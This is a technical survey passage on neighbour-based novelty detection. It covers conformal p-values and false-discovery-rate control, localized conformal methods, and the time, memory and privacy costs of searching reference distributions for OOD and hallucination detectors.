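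In *Conditional Anomaly Detection Using Soft Harmonic Functions*, the shorter workshop version by Valko, Valizadegan and colleagues (2011), 15 clinical experts judged 222 patient-order pairs, with three experts for each pair. The majority of the three decided whether an alert would be clinically relevant. Soft harmonic functions had a higher AUROC than weighted nearest neighbours on the same graph, and also beat the classifier across a range of settings. The AUROC of a method that drew a separate boundary around each outcome stayed below 0.55. The researchers had chosen the 222 cases to cover low, medium and high scores from the classifier, which, if anything, should have favoured the classifier.

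Scores for different orders were not directly comparable because their ranges differed, from 0.1 to 0.9 for one order but only 0.25 to 0.61 for another. Valko and colleagues rescaled each order's scores so that the lowest and highest in the training data became 0 and 1. This improved the results, but a single extreme training case can change the scale for an entire order.

### When each case has many outcomes

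Sometimes a case has many outcomes, such as the blood pressures of a group of people. Each reading can be within the normal range while their distribution is unusual, for instance if almost all are close to the upper limit. Póczos, Xiong and Schneider (*Nonparametric Divergence Estimation with Applications to Machine Learning on Distributions*, 2012) detect such groups by estimating the divergence from a test group to every training group and using the divergence to the k-th nearest group as the novelty score. This score is a version of $S_{\text{dist}}$ in which the distributions have to be estimated from samples, and it does not use the groups' contexts.

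The estimate uses a second neighbour search, this time among individual measurements. Around a measurement x in the first group, let ρ be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same group and ν the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the other group. A short distance means a high density. For groups of N and M measurements in d dimensions, the ratio of the second group's density to the first's is approximately

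$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\approx\frac{(N-1)\,\rho^d}{M\,\nu^d}$$

Póczos and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, for which they need the Bhattacharyya coefficient. This coefficient is the average of √(q/p) over the first group's distribution, so they average the square roots of the estimated ratios over its N measurements and multiply by a correction factor:

$$B_k=\frac{\Gamma(k)^2}{\Gamma(k+\tfrac12)\,\Gamma(k-\tfrac12)}$$

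Suppose the measurements are two-dimensional, N − 1 = M, ρ = 0.2 and ν = 0.4. The second group is then about a quarter as dense as the first around this measurement, and the square root is 0.5. If all measurements gave this value, the coefficient for k = 5 would be 0.946 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47 and the divergence would be −2 ln 0.47 ≈ 1.5.

With a fixed k, each density estimate stays noisy. Averaging over many measurements removes this noise but leaves a constant bias, which $B_k$ corrects. Póczos and colleagues prove that the divergence estimate converges to the true value, but they don't give a rate. Their proof does not cover densities that fall towards zero, such as a Gaussian. Estimates of the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 can differ by direction even though the true divergence is symmetric, so Póczos and colleagues average the estimates in both directions.

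In an image experiment, Póczos and colleagues treated each photograph as a group of about 1,600 small patches, each reduced to two features. The normal photographs showed mountains, coasts, highways and city scenes, and the novel ones showed forests and living rooms. They used 75% of the 200 normal photographs as references and scored a photograph by its divergence to the fifth-nearest reference. Over 100 random runs, the neighbour-based estimate of Rényi divergence gave the best AUROC. The neighbour-based estimate of L2 distance (the square root of the integrated squared difference between two densities) worked badly. So did fitting a mixture of five Gaussians to each photograph, perhaps because of overfitting.

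The ranking changed in a second experiment on galaxy clusters, most of which had 10 to 50 members. The researchers added artificial clusters made of normal galaxies, but with a distribution of features rarely found in real clusters. The L2 estimate worked best, though both neighbour-based estimates still beat the Gaussian alternatives. The best divergence depends on the data, and an operator without examples of novel groups would have no obvious way to choose one.

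### Turning a score into a p-value

None of these scores comes with a threshold that limits false alarms. Conformal novelty detection provides one by comparing the test sample's score S with the scores of n calibration samples, which are normal samples that the researcher kept out of the data used to build the score. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:S_i\ge S\}}{n+1}$$

If 3 of 99 calibration samples score at least as high as the test sample, p is 0.04. The p-value uses only ranks, so it also puts scores with different ranges on a common scale.

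The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the samples would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If a normal test sample is exchangeable with the calibration samples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, apart from ties. Therefore

$$\Pr(p\le t)\le t$$

for every t between 0 and 1. A detector that flags samples with p ≤ 0.05 wrongly flags a normal one at most 5% of the time, whatever the score and however few the calibration samples. With a poor score, it will miss novel samples but will not exceed this limit.

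The limit on false alarms is an average over all normal samples, so some kinds of sample can have many more false alarms than others. It also depends on suitable calibration data. If old hospital records include mistakes with high scores, these raise the p-values of new decisions, making similar mistakes less likely to be flagged.

Where novelty is rare, even this limit can leave more false alarms than correct ones, so researchers often control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged samples that are normal. For a target FDR of α, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the k samples with the smallest p-values. For example, with α = 0.2 and p-values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.13, 0.40 and 0.70, the thresholds are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, so the procedure flags the first two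 samples.

All test samples share the same calibration set, so their p-values are not independent. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the FDR if the score comes from separate training data. *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to scores also trained on the unlabelled test samples. Its detector, AdaDetect, trains a classifier to distinguish some of the normal samples from a mixture of the test samples and the remaining normal samples, which form the calibration set. Novel samples occur only in the mixture, so the classifier can learn to recognise them. AdaDetect still controls the FDR because training treats the calibration and test samples in the mixture alike.

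The calibration set has to be large enough to produce sufficiently small p-values. As a guide, it needs more than m/(αM) samples, where m is the number of test samples, α is the target level, and M is the number of samples the detector will almost certainly flag. With 1,000 test samples and a target level of 0.1, it needs more than 200 samples if M is 50, and more than 10,000 if M is 1.

### Giving more weight to nearby contexts

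For a conditional anomaly, the score must measure how badly the outcome fits its context. A simple choice is the residual, the absolute difference between the outcome and a model's prediction. Suppose hourly bicycle rentals usually differ from the prediction by about 5 at 3 a.m. and by about 100 at 8 a.m. A residual of 60 at 3 a.m. is then far larger than usual, but a plain conformal p-value may miss it because it is calculated from the residuals at all hours, including those like 8 a.m. when a residual of 60 is normal.

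Weighting calibration samples by how close their contexts are to the test context gives similar cases more influence, but it breaks the finite-sample guarantee. The localized conformal p-value (LCP; Wu et al., 2025) restores the guarantee by centring the weights on a random point near the test context. The weighting reduces the number of samples that effectively contribute, so LCP can do worse than the plain p-value when calibration data are scarce.

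Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, use two rankings instead. Their method, data-enhanced localization (DEL), works as follows:

1. For the test sample and every calibration sample, estimate what share of scores in similar contexts is no higher than the sample's own. Contexts count according to a Gaussian function of their distance.
2. Rank the test sample's share among those of the calibration samples, and turn this rank into a p-value as before.

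In the example, a residual of 60 at three in the morning has a share close to 1, because almost all residuals at that hour are lower. The same residual at eight has a much smaller share. The second ranking restores the guarantee, because the method calculates every share in the same way from the same pool of samples.

The "data-enhanced" part adds the other test samples to the pool in the first step. Some of them may be novel, so each one's weight includes an estimate of how probable its score is among normal samples relative to test samples. (The paper's formula inverts this ratio, but its proof uses the correct form.) A further factor ω, between 0 and 1, limits the influence of the test samples. With 500 calibration samples, 1,000 test samples and ω = 0.25, the estimate is about as precise as one from 750 calibration samples, if the ratio is accurate.

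Wu and colleagues prove that a normal test sample has a p-value of at most t with probability no greater than t, as long as it is exchangeable with the calibration samples. Smoothness affects only how many novel samples the method detects, so distant neighbours do not invalidate the p-value. The guarantee is an average over contexts, so the false-alarm rate can differ between contexts, such as three and eight in the morning.

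The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure alone no longer guarantees control of the FDR, because the test samples influence one another's p-values. DEL therefore sets a threshold for each test sample by treating that sample as normal, recomputing the other p-values and counting how many samples are then flagged. It chooses the Gaussian's width similarly, by trying several and keeping the one that flags the most samples. Wu and colleagues prove that the FDR stays below the target if contexts have the same distribution in the calibration and test data. In simulations, the FDR stayed close to the target even when the variance of the test contexts was half that of the calibration contexts.

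### House prices and bicycle rentals

The table shows the share of novel samples detected on two real datasets, with the FDR in brackets (the target was 0.2). The quantile score measures how far an outcome is outside a predicted range, not how far it is from a single prediction.

| Data and score | DEL | LCP | Plain conformal p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, residual | 0.792 (0.152) | 0.615 (0.168) | 0.565 (0.150) |
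| House prices, quantile | 0.642 (0.140) | 0.520 (0.153) | 0.529 (0.133) |
| Bicycle rentals, residual | 0.573 (0.158) | 0.393 (0.238) | 0.258 (0.145) |
| Bicycle rentals, quantile | 0.502 (0.165) | 0.388 (0.209) | 0.383 (0.149) |

The house-price test is partly circular. Wu and colleagues ranked the houses by the same kinds of score that the detectors use, defined the top 10% as novel, and removed them from the normal data. This made normal and novel houses easier to separate than they would be in practice.

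For the bicycle rentals, Wu and colleagues created anomalies by adding the dataset's average rental count and half of that hour's 80th percentile to the true count. At night, the result would be a normal daytime count, so comparing it with similar hours should help. With the residual score, DEL detected more than twice as many anomalies as the plain p-value. LCP exceeded the FDR target with both scores, which they attribute to dependence between rentals over time. Such dependence violates exchangeability, so DEL's lower FDR here is an empirical result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

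DEL could choose among five widths for the Gaussian, while LCP had a fixed one. Simulations suggest that being able to choose the width matters a great deal. With the residual score, DEL caught 68% of novel samples when it chose the width and 34% when the width was fixed. Leaving out the test samples as well reduced this only to 33%. With the quantile score, DEL caught 80% when it chose the width, 62% when the width was fixed, and 38% when the test samples were also left out, so including the test samples helped more than it did with the residual score. In another simulation with nominally the same settings, the plain p-value caught 57% with the residual score, more than DEL with a fixed width.

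The density-ratio estimate can also fail. When Wu and colleagues replaced the simple model used for the estimate with a support vector machine, the fixed-width version with the residual score detected only 1% of novel samples, although the false discovery rate (FDR) stayed below its target.

These tests favoured a method based on neighbours because they measured closeness by a single variable, such as the hour of the day. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian weighting is inefficient for high-dimensional data, such as a patient's record with thousands of features. DEL also had more trouble with rare anomalies. When the share of novel samples in a simulation fell from 20% to 10%, the share of them that DEL caught with the residual score fell from 76% to 12%. When there were only two possible outcomes, such as treating a pneumonia patient at home or in hospital, DEL, LCP and the plain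 p-value all caught fewer than half of the novel samples, even though the normal probabilities of the two outcomes were reversed in those samples.

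## What does the neighbour search cost, and how can it be made cheaper?

A detector that compares test samples with stored ones requires computation and storage that a reference-free score avoids. The model has to process the reference set once for each version of the model, and the detector has to store the resulting distributions and search through them for every test sample.

### Time and memory for an exact search

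Suppose there are n references, each distribution has V numbers, and the model takes time τ for one input. Computing the reference distributions takes nτ, and storing them takes 4nV bytes at 4 bytes per number. An exact search compares the test distribution with every stored one. For the KL, Rényi, Bhattacharyya and Fisher–Rao measures, this takes about nV multiplications and additions per test sample. The number of neighbours k has little effect on search time, because computing n divergences takes much longer than picking out the k smallest.

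The Wasserstein distance can take far longer to compute. If the pairwise distances between values are arbitrary, the time for one exact comparison grows roughly with the cube of V. Wass-to-Data avoids this because its values are positions on a line, so cumulative sums give the Wasserstein distance in about V steps.

If the detector chooses neighbours by input, it searches over inputs or features and then computes only k divergences, but it has to store both the features and the distributions.

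For a text generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one distribution takes 200 KB. Storing 1,200 reference sentences takes 240 MB if the distributions in each sentence are averaged into one, or 4.8 GB if every token's distribution is kept and each sentence has 20 tokens.

The table compares this example with other kinds of reference set. It assumes 30-token source sentences for the attention distributions and 1,000 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

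| Stored for each reference | References | Numbers per reference | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged next-token distribution | 1,200 | 50,000 | 240 MB |
| Attention over the source sentence | 250,000 | 30 | 30 MB |
| Autoencoder code for part of a bottle photograph | 13,376 | 128 | 6.85 MB |
| Class probabilities, ImageNet | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4 GB |
| ResNet-50 features, ImageNet | 1,000,000 | 2,048 | 8.2 GB |

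Storing class probabilities instead of features halves the memory needed on ImageNet, and reduces it to about a fiftieth with ten classes and the 512 features of a ResNet-18.

### Measured run times

RAINPROOF took 0.09 seconds per input with a reference set, 45 times as long as the 0.002 seconds it took without one. Computing the probability of the most likely token took 0.0001 seconds. The Mahalanobis distance took 0.003 seconds per input, after 40 seconds of preparation. Darrin and colleagues list no preparation time for RAINPROOF with references, although its first step is to translate the whole reference set.

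A user would hardly notice a delay of 0.09 seconds, but over a million inputs it adds up to 25 hours, compared with 33 minutes for the reference-free version. Better software might narrow the gap, because reading 240 MB takes 0.012 seconds at 20 GB per second, an ordinary speed for main memory.

The difference was larger for hallucination detection. On a machine with two server processors and no graphics processor, Guerreiro and colleagues scored 3,415 translations in less than half a second with Wass-to-Unif and in just over four minutes with Wass-to-Data. Wass-to-Data therefore took about 0.07 seconds per translation. Each search covers up to 1,000 references, so one comparison takes about 70 microseconds. Adding up the differences between 30 cumulative weights should take well under one microsecond, so software overhead probably accounts for most of the time.

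Mesarcik and colleagues, who compare a test image with the reconstructions of its neighbours, timed the networks but not the search. On a graphics processor, their encoder took 7.41 ms per image and their decoder 9.63 ms, while the ResNet-50 that a competing detector uses to compute features took 43.3 ms. With one neighbour, their networks are about 2.5 times as fast as the ResNet-50. Decoding three neighbours one after another would bring the total to 36.3 ms and remove most of the advantage. Decoding all the references in advance would avoid this extra time, but at one byte per colour value the bottle reconstructions would occupy about 660 MB, roughly 100 times as much as the codes.

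They also claim a 16-fold reduction in search time. This is the ratio of ResNet-50's 2,048 features to the 128 dimensions of their codes, not a measured time. It follows from their formula for a k-d tree, an index that repeatedly splits the references along one coordinate at a time, in which search time is proportional to the number of dimensions and to the logarithm of n. The ratio is plausible, since an exhaustive search also takes time proportional to the number of dimensions, but the logarithm is doubtful. After about 14 halvings, each of the 13,376 bottle codes has its own cell, so no path through the tree uses more than about 14 of the 128 dimensions. The tree can therefore rule out few references, and the search may have to visit most of them.

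In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scoring an ImageNet image by plain feature distance took 10.31 ms, including the classifier's own computation. Scores computed from the classifier's output took about 7.04 ms, so the search added about 3.3 ms. The Mahalanobis distance took 35.83 ms, probably because it computes the distance to each of the 1,000 classes. A neighbour search can therefore be faster than a method that fits a statistical model to the features.

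The 3.3 ms probably depends on processing many images together. Reading 8.2 GB in that time would require about 2.5 TB per second, faster than most graphics processors can read from memory. With a batch, the computer can read each stored vector once and compare it with many test images. The search would likely take longer in a system that receives one image at a time.

### How many references are enough?

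Storing fewer references is the simplest way to reduce all three costs, which fall in proportion. For RAINPROOF, using more than about 1,200 references had very little effect on how well it detected unfamiliar dialogue. Guerreiro and colleagues varied the maximum number of references that Wass-to-Data searches for each translation. The FPR is again the share of translations without hallucinations that the detector flags when it catches 90% of hallucinations.

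| References searched | AUROC | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.830 | 51% |
| 500 | 0.839 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.842 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 0.844 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 0.844 | 48% |

Searching 100 references instead of 1,000 should take about a tenth of the time, and it reduced the AUROC by only 0.012. Beyond 500 references, adding more changed the FPR by no more than repeating the run did.

The ImageNet detector worked about as well with a random 1% of the training images as with all of them. Its average FPR (in these tests, the share of novel images accepted) was 54.3% with 1% and 54.7% with the full set. The time per image fell to 7.04 ms, so the search took almost no measurable time. With contrastive training, using 1% of the images raised the FPR slightly, from 38.5% to 39.2%. In these tests, k was reduced in proportion to the reference set, from 1,000 to 10, because keeping it at 1,000 would have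 measured the distance to a much more remote neighbour.

These averages can hide harm to rare kinds of normal input. If one training image in 100,000 shows a particular kind of object, a million images contain about ten such images, but a random 1% will usually contain none. New images of that kind may then cause false alarms without noticeably changing the AUROC. Choosing references to cover the data evenly would help, but it also keeps more unusual samples, so the set is more likely to contain novel or mislabelled ones. The operator also has to reset the threshold, as after any change to the reference set.

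### Searching only when necessary

A detector can also run a cheap score on every input and search for neighbours only when the result is unclear. If the cheap score takes time c, the search takes time C, and a share s of inputs go on to the search, the average time is

$$c+sC$$

Wass-Combo has this two-stage structure, and Guerreiro and colleagues mention as one reason for it that Wass-to-Unif needs less computation. The two stages improve accuracy but save almost no computation, because the threshold lets only about 0.1% of ordinary translations skip the search, which makes s about 0.999.

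Saving time would require the opposite rule, where translations with a low Wass-to-Unif score skip the search. According to the published error rates, this would help little. Wass-to-Unif has to flag 79% of translations without hallucinations to catch 90% of oscillatory hallucinations, so using it as a first stage would save about a fifth of the time and miss a tenth of these hallucinations. To catch 90% of strongly detached hallucinations, 88% of normal translations would need a search. The rule would work well only for fully detached hallucinations, where the figure is 3%, but Wass-to-Unif already detects these better than the search does.

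RAINPROOF has a similar problem with unfamiliar dialogue. Its reference-free score flags 64% of normal inputs when it catches 95% of novel ones. Using this score to decide which inputs need a search would reduce the average time for a normal input only from 0.09 to about 0.06 seconds. A fast first stage saves much time only if it flags few normal samples while catching the kind of novelty that the search is meant to find.

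Stopping the search early can save time without changing any decision. When the score is the smallest divergence, the detector can accept a sample as soon as it finds one reference within the threshold, since no later reference can raise the minimum. If 12 of 1,200 references are close enough and the detector checks them all in random order, it finds the first after about 90 comparisons on average. Novel samples still require the full search, but they are usually rare. However, the detector no longer computes exact scores for accepted samples, so it cannot rank them.

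### Square roots and ordinary vector indexes

Software for finding nearest neighbours usually works with Euclidean distance between vectors. Some measures of difference between distributions fit this software after a simple transformation. Let the detector replace each probability by its square root. The squared Euclidean distance between two transformed distributions is

$$\sum_j\big(\sqrt{P_j}-\sqrt{Q_j}\big)^2=\sum_jP_j+\sum_jQ_j-2\sum_j\sqrt{P_jQ_j}=2-2\,BC(P,Q)$$

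where BC is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the sum of $\sqrt{P_jQ_j}$. The last step holds because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1.

The reference with the smallest Euclidean distance therefore has the largest BC. It is also the nearest by the Bhattacharyya distance, the Fisher–Rao distance, the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 and the Hellinger distance, $\sqrt{1-BC}$, because these all depend only on BC. In the example with three animals, the squared distance between the transformed test photograph and reference B is 0.0032, so BC is 0.9984, which gives the Fisher–Rao distance of 0.114 found earlier. An ordinary index can find the neighbour, and one short calculation then gives the score.

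Square roots also make it easier to store the numbers in 2 bytes instead of 4. The usual 2-byte format rounds values below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, and many improbable words have probabilities that small. If the detector stores square roots, only probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁵ become zero.

An index can save time by searching approximately. One common method sorts the references into clusters, compares the test vector with the centre of each cluster, and searches only the clusters with the nearest centres. With a million references in 1,000 equal clusters, searching the nearest ten requires about 11,000 comparisons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* recommends approximate search for very large collections, but its experiments used an exact index from Faiss, a vector search library, so the reported times do not show how much time an approximate index would save.

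An approximate search sometimes returns a reference that is not the nearest. When the neighbour is chosen by distribution, this error can only raise the score, so it may cause a false alarm but cannot make the detector miss a sample that an exact search would flag at the same threshold. Setting the threshold with the same approximate index accounts for the higher scores. When the neighbour is chosen by input, the error can also lower the score.

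The square-root method covers RAINPROOF's Fisher–Rao version but not its most accurate one, which uses a Rényi divergence of an order close to 0. For any order α between 0 and 1, the divergence is smallest when the sum

$$\sum_jP_j^\alpha\,Q_j^{1-\alpha}$$

is largest. This is the inner product of two vectors, one of which depends only on the reference. The detector can therefore compute and store $P^\alpha$ in advance, and a single matrix multiplication then compares a test sample with every reference. Some vector indexes also search for the largest inner product approximately. At low orders, however, the entries of $P^\alpha$ are all drawn towards 1 and the inner products are close together, so small errors can change the neighbour.

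### Searching by KL divergence

No single transformation applied to both references and test samples can turn KL divergence into a Euclidean distance, because KL divergence, unlike Euclidean distance, can change when its two arguments are swapped.

*Fast Kd-trees for the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and other Decomposable Bregman Divergences* (2025) compared the ten nearest neighbours by KL divergence with the ten nearest by Euclidean distance for 10,000 test samples. The two sets differed for 9,962 samples and had no member in common for 134. A novelty detector may still make the same decisions with either set, since replacing one of ten neighbours with another at nearly the same distance hardly changes the score. The paper measured Euclidean distance between the distributions themselves. Taking square roots first should improve the agreement, because the KL divergence between two similar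 distributions is approximately twice the squared distance between their square roots. For reference B, the KL divergence is 0.0065 and the squared distance is 0.0032.

The paper adapts k-d trees to KL and other divergences that are sums of one term per coordinate. Each part of a k-d tree covers a range of values in each coordinate, so the search can add up the smallest possible terms and skip any part that cannot contain a closer reference. On three datasets, the k-d tree took 0.43, 0.08 and 0.04 seconds to build, compared with 10.05, 6.27 and 1.30 seconds for a KL ball tree, an earlier index that groups references into regions defined by the divergence. But a tree is built only once, and it is unlikely to help RAINPROOF, where about ten halvings separate 1,200 references with 50,000 coordinates each.

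An ordinary index can also find the exact KL neighbour, because KL divergence in either direction is never smaller than the squared distance between the square roots of the two distributions. The detector retrieves references in order of that distance, computes the KL divergence of each and keeps the smallest value. It can stop when the squared distance to the next reference exceeds that value. In the example, B comes first, with a KL divergence of 0.0065. The next reference, A, has a squared distance of 0.21, so neither A nor C can be closer than B by KL divergence, and the search ends after one KL calculation. The method saves less computation when the test sample is far from every reference, because many references may then have a squared distance below the smallest KL divergence.

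For a small reference set, an exhaustive search is simpler. With the reference first, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_jP_j\ln P_j-\sum_jP_j\ln Q_j$$

The first sum depends only on the reference, so the detector can store it as a single number. The second is an inner product, and one matrix multiplication computes it for all references.

### Private data and model updates

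A neighbour-based detector needs reference data for as long as it is in use, even if the operator would prefer to delete the training data after training. Keeping only the distributions may still reveal the text. If a translation of 20 tokens contains a patient's surname as one token, and the model was certain of that token, the surname has a probability of about 0.05 in the stored average. Anyone with access to the distribution could recover the surname and most of the other words. Attention distributions reveal less because they contain only weights and positions. Darrin and colleagues present being able to show an operator the nearest reference sentence as an advantage of their method, but this requires keeping the sentence itself.

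An operator can take references from public text instead of the training set if the text resembles the normal inputs closely enough. Guerreiro and colleagues tested Wass-to-Data with existing human translations as references, as well as with the model's own translations. The model processed each human translation as if it were its own output, and the detector stored the resulting attention. The AUROC was 0.840, compared with 0.842 for the best of the model's own translations. Using human translations saves the work of generating and rating new ones, since the model can process all the words of a finished translation at once.

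Deleting one person's data is easy if the detector stores each reference sample separately. But an index may need rebuilding afterwards, and the model may still reflect the deleted data.

When the model changes, every stored distribution has to be recomputed, because the new model would give the same inputs different distributions. At 7.04 ms per image, this takes about two hours for a million ImageNet images and 70 seconds for 1% of them. The operator then has to rebuild the index and set a new threshold with fresh normal samples. Changing the softmax temperature, which controls how evenly a text generator spreads its probabilities, also requires another run, because the distribution at each step cannot be recovered from the averages. Changing the order of the Rényi divergence needs no new run if the detector has kept the original averages.

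Updates are harder to manage when another company runs the model and may change it without notice. Normal inputs could then look novel because the detector compares the new model's distributions with the old model's. The operator can check for this by regularly resubmitting a few reference inputs. If the model generates text without random sampling, each new distribution should match its stored copy almost exactly, and a larger difference means that the reference set needs replacing. Retrieving full distributions also takes bandwidth, whether or not the detector uses references. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 4 bytes per probability, a 20-token translation requires a transfer of 4 MB.
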